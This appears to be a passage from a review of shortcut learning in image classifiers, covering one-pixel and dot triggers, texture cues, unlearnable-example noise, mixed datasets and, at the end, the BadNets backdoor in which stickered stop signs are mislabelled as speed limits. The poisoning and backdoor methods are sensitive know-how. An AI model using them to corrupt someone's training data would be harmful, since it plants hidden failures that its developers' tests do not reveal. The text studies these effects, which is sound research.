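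The network may have depended on the altered pixels more than the 72.43% suggests, because the shuffled pixels may have been weaker triggers than the originals. The paper's formula defines an alteration as the difference between a pixel's old and new values. Adding that difference to a photograph with a different original value gives a colour that is not exactly the one the network saw in training. The remaining 27.57% is therefore not necessarily evidence that the network was using the object.

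### Position, colour and size of the mark

The drop to 15.56% needed a carefully chosen pixel. For each class, a program tried eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each set to zero or to the maximum) at every position, making 8,192 combinations. It kept the one with the largest average change to the class's images relative to the variance of that change. The chosen pixel therefore stood out in nearly every image of the class. When Wu and colleagues chose the position and colour at random, trigger-free accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 percentage points. When the program chose the pixels using only 1% of the training images and applied them to the whole training set, trigger-free accuracy was 32.87%.

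The random pixel is the better guide to what a camera fault might do, since a fault would not necessarily fall on the most conspicuous spot. The classifier still lost nearly half its accuracy with the random pixel. But experiments of this kind cannot show how often real collections contain such marks, because the experimenters added the marks themselves.

Malhotra and Bowers had found that their networks depended completely on a single pixel, and accuracy fell to chance when they removed it. They used different networks and image sizes, which may explain some of the gap between their result and the 50.67%. The results may also differ because Wu and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the training images, as most developers do, so the pixel did not stay in exactly the same place.

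In an appendix, Wu and colleagues fixed either the pixel's position or its colour for each class, but not both. With fixed positions and random colours, ResNet-18 scored 46.22% on unaltered images. With fixed colours and varying positions, it scored 85.34%, not far below the 94.01% of ordinary training. Fixing both lowered accuracy much more than fixing either one. Adding pixels lowered it further, although it was already low with one pixel. Accuracy was 15.24% with two altered pixels per class, 9.74% with three and 9.71% with four.

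With a larger mark, colour reduced accuracy more than position did, the reverse of the one-pixel results. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, painted a small dot on each CIFAR-10 training image. In one version, the dot's colour indicated the class and its position was random, so that all cars had a blue dot, for example. ResNet-18's accuracy on images without dots fell from 75.1% to 28.5%. In another version, the dot's position indicated the class, and accuracy fell to 41.9%. These figures are averages of three runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the position version is wide (±7 points). The 75.1% baseline is low for CIFAR-10, so the size of the drop is not directly comparable with the one-pixel results.

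Colour probably mattered more for the dot than for the single pixel because few photographs contain a disc of one pure colour. The dot covered roughly 2.5% of the image, or about 26 pixels. Many photographs have a single blue pixel somewhere, so a blue pixel at an unknown position is weak evidence of a car. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies, and an experiment that varied only the size of the mark would test it properly.

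The location results also qualify a claim by Geirhos and colleagues that a convolutional network could not have learned their location shortcut with stars and moons. ResNet-18 is convolutional, yet it depended on the positions of a dot and of a pixel with random colours. Practical convolutional networks evidently get some information about location, probably from how their filters respond at the edges of the image.

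The mark does not have to be identical in every image of a class. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) gave each class a number and stamped it on the training images as a half-transparent watermark, using a different handwriting sample each time. On CIFAR-10, this lowered a ResNet-18's best accuracy on unaltered images over 50 epochs from above 70% to below 40%. A fixed pattern of bright points, which changed about 22 of an image's 3,072 colour values, had a similar effect.

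On the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes, the best accuracy stayed below 30% with either kind of mark, while networks trained the same way on unaltered images easily passed 50%. Chance is 0.1%, so the networks trained on marked images had still learned a good deal about the objects. Evtimov and colleagues reported the best accuracy from each run, which may have come early in training, before the network depended fully on the mark. They lacked the computing power to try many settings on ImageNet, so the figures are rough.

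### How many images must carry the trigger

All the results so far come from training sets with full coverage. Müller and colleagues never painted dots on only some of the images, so their dot experiment cannot show how quickly recognition returns as coverage falls. They did vary coverage slightly in a two-class task with geese and pelicans from ImageNet, where they put a logo or a text watermark on one of the two classes. They used greyscale images to make the classes harder to tell apart.

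A network trained on images without a trigger was 78.9% accurate. When every training image of one class and none of the other had the logo, accuracy on images without the logo was 51.9%. When the watermark was used instead, accuracy on images without it was 52.4%. Random guessing would score 50%, but so would putting every unmarked photograph in the class that had no trigger in training.

Müller and colleagues then put the trigger on 98% of one class and 2% of the other. Accuracy rose only to 53.8% for the logo and 53.5% for the watermark. These exceptions had almost no effect, whereas a single exception was enough to remove the trigger's weight in the widest-margin example with three points. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so 2% is at most 26 images, few enough for a network the size of ResNet-18 to memorise. By memorising them, the network could lower its loss on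 the exceptions without learning to tell geese from pelicans.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* has the best measurements over a wider range of cue reliability. Its cue is a texture laid over the whole photograph, so it is visible but not small. Each CIFAR-10 class had its own texture. The experimenters varied the share of training images that carried their own class's texture, and gave the rest another class's texture. For the comparison below, they fitted a simple linear classifier to features from seven fixed sources, mostly networks already trained on other images, rather than training whole networks. The figures are averages over the seven sources.

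| Training images with their own class's texture | Ordinary test | Removal test: texture removed | Swap test: answer follows the object | Swap test: answer follows the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance level) | 57.9% | 65.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 66.1% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 65.7% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 62.7% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 35.6% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

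As the texture became more reliable, the ordinary test score went up and the swap test score went down. Accuracy with the texture removed hardly changed until the texture was right 75% of the time, then fell by almost half between 75% and 100%. The removal test alone would reveal little wrong with the 75% classifier, although a misleading texture determined its answer in nearly three cases out of ten. The study has no measurements between 75% and 100%, where the curve is steepest. The logo results suggest that at 98% a network may still behave much as it does at 100%.

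The linear classifiers had an advantage because the pretrained networks had already computed features that describe objects. Networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs depended on the texture far more at the same level of reliability. When the texture matched the label in 75% of the training images, they followed the texture on 74.7% of the swap test images and the object on 8.8%. When it always matched, they followed the texture on every test image. These were weak classifiers, since they followed the object on only 30.5% of the test images even when the texture was uninformative. Better-trained networks might continue to follow the object at higher levels of texture reliability.

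The same study also varied the strength of the texture. When the texture was fully reliable, the linear classifiers followed the object on 28.2% of swap test images with the faintest overlay, and this share fell steadily to 7.8% with the strongest. The theory left open whether dependence on a trigger grows gradually or all at once as the trigger gets stronger. In these linear classifiers it grew gradually, as the worked example had predicted, but the results do not show whether the same is true of a nonlinear network that learns its own features.

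### A handful of marked images

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how few training images with an added pattern can detectably affect a neural network. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and two sets of 60,000 small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They added a fixed pattern to a few images of a single target class (one, three, five, ten and so on) and kept the labels correct. The patterns included a small square in the top left corner and random noise over the whole image.

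To measure the effect, the researchers added the pattern to test images and checked how the network's probability for the target class changed. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images for which this probability rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the score increased significantly when the number of marked training images went from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes that they report in detail. In some cases, one marked image among 60,000 was enough.

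Small patterns generally had lower scores than noise spread over the whole image, so the figure of one to three images should not be applied to a yellow square. Yang and colleagues examined the weights of simple networks trained on digits, using a small corner mark as the trigger. The weights on the pixels in that corner were negligible in networks trained with no marked images and larger in those trained with 10, 100 and 2,000.

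A network with a raised spurious score can still recognise images without the pattern. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed in these experiments, because nearly all training images of the target class were unmarked. Accuracy dropped when Yang and colleagues added the pattern to every test image, because the pattern made the network more likely to assign images of other classes to the target class. A few marked training images can therefore make a classifier vulnerable to the pattern, but it becomes unable to recognise objects without the pattern only when a large share of the class's training images carry it.

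The experiments also showed that marked images were less private, because an outsider could tell more easily whether a marked image had been in the training set than whether an ordinary one had. This suggests that the network memorised the marked images individually, and is further evidence that it treated them differently.

### Which cue a network uses when several would do

In a dataset that wasn't deliberately designed, a label often goes with several cues at once. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets from pictures of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation were each enough on their own to get every label right. In a three-class task, for example, all training images of one class might be small red triangles and all those of another large blue squares, with each class also having its own orientation.

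The test images combined colours and shapes freely. A network that relies only on colour therefore matches the colour label in every image and the shape label in a third of them, by coincidence.

Three types of network (a plain feedforward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer) relied mainly on colour, scoring near 100% for the colour label. The feedforward network and the transformer stayed at about 33% for the other cues. The ResNet-20 also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. The order was the same for all ten random starting points. When the experimenters left out colour as a cue, size took its place.

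Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by the complexity of each cue, which they estimated from the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn the cue's labels with less than 1% error on the training set. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. One of the three networks they tested belongs to the same family as ResNet-20, so the measure's agreement with that network's preferences is less surprising. But the feedforward network and the transformer, which are built quite differently, also preferred colour. By this measure, a coloured mark on a photograph should also be a simpler cue than the shape of a real object.

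The results on photographs of faces were less clear. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these accounted for the networks' full accuracy, so they were probably also using some cue that nobody had labelled. All such experiments on natural images have this weakness, because the experimenter can balance only the cues that somebody has annotated.

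Like the swap test, tests with mixed cues show only which cue the classifier favours. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises a related concern about the older experiments with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. It suppresses one cue at a time instead of making two compete. Measured this way, convolutional networks were not inherently biased towards texture. They were very sensitive to local shape (the form of small parts of an object), and modern training methods reduced that sensitivity.

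*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues the opposite, that purely feed-forward convolutional networks are texture-biased because of how they are built, and that more data or augmentation will not change this. It describes the literature as split and unresolved. That is fair for the argument about texture, but classifiers can depend on small triggers whichever side is right, because a pixel at a fixed position is neither a texture nor a shape. Transformers also failed in much the same way as convolutional networks in the one-pixel and equal-cue experiments.

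### Whether early training protects a network

The argument from the shared error suggests that a network that learned the object first might not switch to a trigger that appeared later. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* tests this by training networks first on images where texture was an unreliable guide to the label, and then on images where it almost always indicated the label.

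Early training on images with unreliable textures helped in simple tasks. In a task with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network trained in the usual way classified 5.6% of the swap test images by shape, compared with 81.2% for one trained first on random textures. With handwritten digits, the early training helped more when the texture had been less reliable. After one epoch on the later images, a small convolutional network classified by digit 63.3% of the time if the texture had matched the correct label in 25% of the early images, and 12.5% of the time if it had matched in 75%.

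With CIFAR-10 photographs, the benefit disappeared almost immediately. Networks that had started with an uninformative texture followed the object on 30.5% of the swap test images before the texture became reliable. After one epoch with the reliable texture, they followed the object on 4.7% and the texture on 82.7%. By 48 epochs, every network followed the texture in nearly all cases, regardless of its early training. A plausible reason for the difference is that the networks had learned shapes and digits well but photographs poorly, which left a large error on the photographs that the texture could reduce.

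Blurring or otherwise degrading the early images did not have the same effect as making the texture unreliable. In the experiments with fixed features, classifiers fitted to degraded images with a fully reliable texture followed the object on only 5.6% of the swap test images. Accuracy on ordinary test images revealed little about this in a comparison of two classifiers that used features from the same vision transformer. The one trained on clear images where the texture was right half the time scored 89.4% on ordinary test images and followed the object on 72.5% of the swap test images. The one trained on degraded images where the texture was always right scored 89.1% on ordinary test images but followed the object on only 3.7% of the swap test images.

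Poor early learning cannot fully explain the failure. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on unaltered CIFAR-10, where such a network reaches about 94% accuracy, and continued its training on images with one altered pixel per class. It too ended up failing on unaltered images. Scimeca and colleagues observed a similar drift. They trained a ResNet-20 to use shape, changed its parameters at random, and resumed training on images where all cues indicated the same label. The larger the changes, the more the network relied on colour afterwards. A network that began by using colour kept using it even after large changes.

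Both studies connect this with the surface of the loss over all possible parameter settings. The surface was flatter and wider around a network that used the simple cue, so many nearby settings also gave a low loss. That would make such a solution easier to reach and harder to leave. The pictures of these surfaces cover only a few directions out of thousands or millions, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. The fine-tuning result matters in practice because developers often start from a network that someone else trained on a large and varied collection. If every image they then add carries a trigger, the network can lose its original ability to recognise the objects.

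## Experiments with faint patterns spread over the whole image

A person looking through a training set could find most of the dots, logos and watermarks described so far. Other patterns alter every pixel so slightly that the photographs look normal. Most of the evidence about these patterns comes from research on unlearnable examples, which are correctly labelled images with such patterns added so that models trained on them do badly on unaltered images. They are meant to stop companies from training on people's photographs without asking, as some have done to build face recognition systems from pictures on the web.

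In most of these experiments, each red, green or blue value changes by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a pattern can be as strong as a visible mark. We can compare the two by scaling the colour values to run from 0 to 1 and measuring the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 moves it by √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves it by √3, or about 1.73. A classifier can add up the pattern's thousands of tiny changes, even though people notice only the pixel.

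### Noise that makes the training error small

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to increase a trained network's loss and make it give a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues instead looked for slight changes that reduce the loss on the correct label, and called them error-minimising noise. As in the argument from the shared error, an image that a network already classifies correctly and with confidence hardly changes the weights, so the network learns almost nothing about what the object looks like or anything else in the image.

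This reasoning is incomplete, because whoever trains on the images will start with a new network. Its random weights don't link the pattern to any label, so the error is large on every image at first, and learning either the pattern or the object could reduce it. The network will fail to learn the object only if it learns the pattern first. The noise therefore has to work as a trigger, and it matters whether the noise is correlated with the label.

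Huang and colleagues tested this with random noise of the same maximum strength. The network learned the objects normally when they drew new noise for every image. But when they drew noise once per class and added it to every image in that class, the network stopped learning anything useful after about the fifteenth pass through the training set. The only difference was whether the noise indicated the label, so the harm cannot come from the noise degrading the photographs.

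With random noise, the network learned something about the objects in the early passes, so a developer who stopped training then could avoid much of the damage. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy low throughout training, both with one pattern per class, as described earlier, and with a separate pattern for each image. With separate patterns, ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. Huang and colleagues thought that separate patterns had no explicit correlation with the label and must work differently from shared ones, but later work found a correlation.

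### A linear classifier can read the patterns

By 2022, several groups had produced unlearnable examples by quite different methods. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a property the patterns shared. They subtracted the original images from the altered ones, labelled each remaining pattern with the class of its photograph, and fitted simple classifiers to the patterns alone. The table gives the share of training examples each classifier got right.

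| What the classifier had to fit | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Patterns designed to cause errors on unaltered images (two methods) | 100% | 100% |
| Error-minimising patterns, one per image | 100% | 100% |
| Patterns that push a trained network away from the correct label | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Patterns that push a trained network towards a chosen wrong label | 100% | 100% |

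A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can fit almost anything, but this one had 3,072 inputs and 50,000 examples, and it could fit only half of the photographs. The patterns must therefore be much simpler than the photographs. Although each image has its own pattern, the patterns within a class are similar enough for straight boundaries to separate them from those of other classes. In the terms of the work on simplicity bias, they are about the simplest kind of feature a network could find.

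Yu and colleagues then tested whether separability was enough to cause the damage. They generated random patterns that a linear classifier could separate, without using the photographs or any trained network, and added them to the training images. ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.69% to 13.54%, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise. Three other networks scored between 10.6% and 28.3%. The patterns could not have depended on anything specific to the photographs, so these results are good evidence that a network can learn an easily separated pattern instead of the object.

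Accuracy fell only on the altered classes. When Yu and colleagues altered three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy was 94.0% on the other seven and 0.6% on those three. Malhotra and Bowers had found the same division when they marked three classes with a pixel, and accuracy on their marked classes was also below chance. Yu and colleagues also altered the images of 50 people in a set of photographs of 10,575 people. The network recognised those 50 in 13.6% of their unaltered test photographs and the others in more than 80% of theirs.

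### Why thousands of tiny changes can outweigh a photograph

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved that when each class has its own random pattern, a linear classifier that recognises the patterns alone can also recognise them in photographs, despite the other details there. In their theorem, the pattern raises or lowers every colour value of an image by the same small amount ε. The direction is random for each value but the same for all images of a class.

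Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's d colour values by the corresponding value in a class's pattern and adds the products. If the image carries that pattern, the pattern contributes ε² at every position, or dε² in total. The photograph's products have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is typically no larger than about ε√d. The pattern's contribution therefore grows faster than the photograph's as the number of colour values increases. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the pattern contributes about 3.0 and the photograph typically contributes at most about 1.7 in either direction.

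The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that a linear classifier can separate the altered images. For 50,000 images in ten classes, the limit rises above zero only when each image has about 250,000 colour values, roughly 80 times as many as in CIFAR-10. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover CIFAR-10, but a linear classifier that used the ten patterns as its weights still labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly.

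Zhu and colleagues also tested networks trained with five kinds of pattern on held-out images, with and without the pattern. Accuracy was almost exactly 100% with the pattern and between 10% and 15% without it. The networks did better on images with the pattern than any network in these experiments did on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy that seems too high for the task is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut.

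### Patterns built from linear classifiers

In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) made their patterns using only a linear classifier, whereas most earlier methods had used deep networks. Training on images with these patterns reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other networks scored between 14.05% and 20.32%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 72.70% to 2.11%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

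These results show that finding a pattern that misleads a deep network doesn't require a deep network. They are weaker evidence about separability itself, because the method makes the pattern easy for a linear classifier to detect and also makes the rest of the photograph less informative to that classifier. The random patterns of Yu and colleagues leave the information in the photographs unchanged, so they isolate the effect of separability better.

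Liu and colleagues also ran a swap test, putting patterns from training images on randomly chosen test photographs. The network predicted the pattern's class 96.36% of the time. In the similar test by Wu and colleagues, with one altered pixel per class, the figure was 72.43%. The faint pattern may have transferred better because it changes any photograph in nearly the same way, whereas the altered pixels could change colour when moved.

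### Cases that separability does not explain

Separable patterns do not always lower accuracy on unaltered images. Yu and colleagues built their successful patterns from small blocks of equal values, so that neighbouring pixels changed together. When they left out this step, the patterns were still separable, but networks trained with random cropping and flipping kept a high accuracy on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues observed that such augmentation can easily destroy linear separability, so a pattern that is separable in the stored images may not be separable in the cropped and flipped versions that the network processes.

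Separability is not necessary either. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the linear test on a wider range of patterns and found a counterexample in autoregressive patterns, where a fixed rule determines each value from its neighbours. Images of the same class therefore share the rule but not the pattern. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these patterns, compared with 53.88% of the unaltered photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive patterns classified only 13.77% of unaltered images correctly.

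A linear classifier gives each pixel position a fixed weight, so it has difficulty detecting a relation between neighbouring pixels that can hold anywhere in the image. The small filters of a convolutional network are well suited to this, and a simple two-layer convolutional network can tell the autoregressive patterns apart. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity may describe effective patterns better than linear separability. Linear separability is then a common way, but not the only way, for a pattern to be available to a network in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

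The swap test by Liu and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. It included an earlier kind of error-minimising noise, designed to survive a common defence, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier separates perfectly. If the network used the same information as the linear classifier, its answers should follow the noise when the noise is moved to other photographs. They did so only 17.97% of the time, although the network also did badly on unaltered images. The network may have learned something that appears only when the noise is combined with the photograph it was made for. The two studies used different copies of the noise, so someone would have to run both tests on one set of images to be sure.

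Liu and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that unlearnable examples make deep networks behave more like linear ones and so limit what they can learn. They tested this indirectly by measuring how much accuracy fell when they made a tiny change to each test image in the direction that most increased the loss, on the grounds that more linear networks are more vulnerable to such changes. With a change of 1/255 per colour value, accuracy fell by 44.4 percentage points for a network trained on half altered and half unaltered images, compared with 28.0 points for one trained only on unaltered images. All eight kinds of pattern they tested made accuracy fall further than it did with unaltered training images alone.

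However, a network that relies on faint patterns should be vulnerable to faint changes whether or not it is linear. The results for autoregressive patterns fit this simpler explanation. A linear classifier cannot detect these patterns, yet at the smallest step they added 25.15 points to the loss of accuracy, compared with 16.40 for the patterns that Liu and colleagues designed to be linear. Their measurements support the claim that the networks become more sensitive, but not the claim that linearity causes the failure.

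### What the network still learns about the objects

The altered photographs still contain the information needed to recognise the objects. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that removing fine detail from the images before training was enough to make several existing kinds of unlearnable example learnable again. Researchers dispute whether an ordinary network extracts any of this information. A network that scores near chance on unaltered images may still have learned more than the pattern, although such a score is often taken to mean that it hasn't. The score depends on the final answer, and a network can compute useful features in its earlier layers that its last layer ignores.

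Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked for such features by replacing the last layer of a trained ResNet-18 and training only the new layer on 5,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They then measured accuracy on the test set. They repeated this with the network saved after each pass through the altered data, and reported the best result. The baseline was a network with random weights.

| Pattern in the training images | Accuracy after ordinary training | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
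|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | not applicable | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per image | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Separable random patterns from Yu and colleagues | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| One altered pixel per class | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03% | 66.79% |
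| Patterns that increase a trained network's error | 7.96% | 69.99% |

Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to what the networks had learned. Class-wise random noise left accuracy at chance, but at some point in training the network's features supported 66.79% accuracy. After training with class-wise error-minimising noise, the best network was slightly worse than one with random weights. So networks trained with some patterns learned a good deal about the objects, while those trained with others apparently learned very little.

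The best result often came early in training. With random noise and autoregressive patterns, useful features appeared in the first few passes and then deteriorated. Huang and colleagues had seen similar early success with class-wise random noise. The argument from the shared error explains why the useful features stop improving, but not why they get worse.

With the patterns that increase a trained network's error, the useful features kept improving throughout training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that these patterns consist of features networks normally use for classification. For example, a photograph of a cat might carry faint traces of what a network associates with dogs, while its label remains "cat". A network trained on many such images would learn real features but attach them to the wrong classes. This would explain why the network's ordinary accuracy of 7.96% is below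 chance, and why a new last layer recovers so much accuracy. This failure differs from reliance on a meaningless mark, even though a linear classifier can learn both kinds of pattern.

The result has limited practical importance because the experiment used 5,000 unaltered images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on that many images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, scored 82.6% in the experiments by Yu and colleagues and 68.78% in those by Liu and colleagues. Someone who had those images would gain little or nothing from the features learned on altered data. The experiment is still good evidence that a network can contain information about the object even though it fails the removal test.

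Sandoval-Segura and colleagues go further and say that every altered dataset taught the network something useful, because the loss with a new last layer was always lower than with random weights. But the loss with random weights was 2.379, which is worse than the 2.303 from giving all ten classes equal probability, so a loss below 2.379 is weak evidence that the network learned something useful. For class-wise error-minimising noise, the lower accuracy is at least as relevant.

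### When the label is not the only thing to predict

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained one network to classify the scene in a picture, find distinctive points, estimate distances and divide the picture into regions. Training on altered images did little harm to performance on any of these tasks, about as much as random noise did. This was true even of scene classification, although the patterns are supposed to disrupt classification.

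The failure on the other tasks is easy to explain if the pattern is a trigger. A pattern that identifies a scene as a kitchen gives no information about how far away each part of the picture is. The error on distances stays large, so the network has to keep learning from the picture's contents. It can then use the features it learns for classification too. But this does not explain why the part of the network that classifies scenes didn't rely on the pattern anyway. Ye and colleagues suggest that conflicts between the tasks contribute, and that the patterns may be more fragile than the pictures' own features.

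They conclude that shortcuts are only one cause of unlearnability. They base part of their argument on a new measure, which counts the network parameters for which a small change can strongly affect the training loss. They divide the count for a network trained on altered images by the count for one trained on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 0.157 for one altered pixel per class and 0.187 for error-minimising noise, so the networks trained on altered images had less than a fifth as many of these parameters.

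Low ratios are consistent with the shortcut account, because once a network has learned a simple trigger, its training loss is close to zero and small changes to the parameters have little effect. However, the ratio does not track accuracy. On a hundred classes from ImageNet, five of the six kinds of altered data had ratios above 1, even though the networks scored no more than 5% on unaltered images. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that test accuracy is an incomplete measure of unlearnability, but it could equally mean that their ratio measures something else. Their comparison between types of network is also hard to interpret, because some of the published ratios divide by the count for the same type of network and others by the count for ResNet-18. The results on several tasks are therefore stronger evidence than the ratio, which is meant to explain them.

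### Mixing altered and unaltered images

All the large drops in accuracy so far came from training sets in which every image of the affected classes had a pattern. Yu and colleagues altered only part of the CIFAR-10 training set. For each mixture of altered and unaltered images, they also trained a ResNet-18 on the unaltered images alone, to find out what the altered ones added.

| Share of images altered | Unaltered part alone | With error-minimising noise added | With error-increasing patterns added | With separable random patterns added |
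|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.7% |

Accuracy on unaltered test images depended almost entirely on the unaltered training images. The altered images added very little, but they did no harm. In the last row, adding 45,000 images with separable patterns to the 5,000 unaltered ones cut the unaltered share from 100% to 10%, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The theories discussed earlier differ on whether the number of exceptions or their share determines what a network learns, and in this experiment the number mattered far more.

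Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the direction of the weight updates. The average update from the altered images was nearly at right angles to the average update from the unaltered ones. A small step in one direction then leaves the loss on the other group almost unchanged. If α is the share of altered images and η is the size of the step, the loss on the unaltered images changes in one small step by approximately

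−η(1 − α) × (length of the gradient on the unaltered images)²

The altered images slow learning, through the factor 1 − α, but don't reverse it. The formula assumes that the right angle holds throughout training, which Liu and colleagues checked by experiment but didn't prove. The argument from the shared error gives a similar result more simply, because images that the network already classifies confidently by their pattern produce only small updates of any kind.

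As in the experiments on visible cues, accuracy without the cue falls steeply only when nearly all the training images carry it. These results look less consistent with the experiment by Müller and colleagues, in which the logo was on 98% of one class and 2% of the other and accuracy without it stayed close to chance. That experiment had at most 26 exceptions per class, whereas the CIFAR-10 mixture with 90% altered images still had about 500 unaltered images per class. The difference in results may therefore come from the number of exceptions rather than the faintness of the pattern. Testing a faint pattern and a visible logo on the same images, both at 98% coverage, would settle the question.

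Experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that a network can be highly accurate on images without a pattern and still respond to the pattern. A swap test on the networks in the table would show whether the pattern still overrides the object when both are present.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report that mixing altered images with originals did reduce accuracy. A network trained on the original CIFAR-10 images scored 95.12%, and one trained only on images altered by their method scored 28.12%. Training on half original and half altered images gave 69.68%. The original half alone gave 91.16%, so adding the altered half lowered accuracy by more than 21 percentage points. Adding images altered by the method of Huang and colleagues to the same original half gave 92.51%, in line with the results of Yu and colleagues.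 The 69.68% result therefore applies only to this one method, and altering half a dataset may not usually have this effect.

Zhang and colleagues' method changes the images so that different classes become more similar in the features of a ResNet-18, rather than giving each class its own pattern. This resembles training on confusing examples more than training on triggers, which may be why the altered images interfere with what the network learns from the original ones. The aim is to increase the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

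That estimate depends on which images the ResNet-18 treats as similar. If people can still recognise the objects in the altered photographs, as the method intends, then they can classify them with a much lower error rate than the estimate. The paper proves only that the estimated error does not fall, which is weaker than proving that the images are harder for every possible classifier. The accuracy figures do not depend on the proof, and they show that faint changes can damage training even when some of the images are unaltered, though probably not by acting as a trigger.

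## Traffic sign classifiers trained with stickers and other added cues

The stop signs with a yellow square were an invented example, but researchers have trained sign classifiers on images with stickers and coloured marks. In the best-known study, the signs with stickers were given a wrong label, and the classifier still recognised signs without stickers. Adding stickers to correctly labelled signs can do more to impair the classifier's recognition of signs without them.

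### BadNets, a sticker with a wrong label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the risk that when a company pays someone else to train its network, the trainer could plant a backdoor that the company's own tests would not reveal. Their example was a network that finds traffic signs in street photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They used 8,612 images from a US collection.

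Gu and colleagues copied some training images of traffic signs, digitally added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and gave the copies a false label. In the main experiment, they labelled the stop signs with stickers "speed limit". They trained one network for each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) and compared them with an ordinary network.

| Training | Unmarked stop signs correct | Unmarked speed-limit signs correct | Unmarked warning signs correct | All unmarked signs correct | Stickered stop signs classified as "speed limit" |
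|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed limits, while their overall accuracy on signs without stickers hardly changed. However, all three recognised speed-limit signs without stickers less often than the ordinary network did. In their training sets, the sticker appeared only with the label "speed limit", so a missing sticker may have counted slightly against that label, as a missing square counted against "stop" in the linear example. Some of the difference could also be chance, because only one network was trained for each sticker.

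A sticker covers part of the sign, which could cause errors even in a network that has never seen a sticker. Gu and colleagues measured this in a second experiment, where they gave stickered signs of every type a randomly chosen wrong label. The yellow square lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%, so most of the backdoored network's errors on stickered signs came from what it had learned about the square.

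In all these tests the stickers existed only in the image files. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The dependence can evidently carry over from a digital sticker to a paper one, but a still photograph of a single sign gives no error rate for a camera in a moving car, where the distance, angle and light keep changing.

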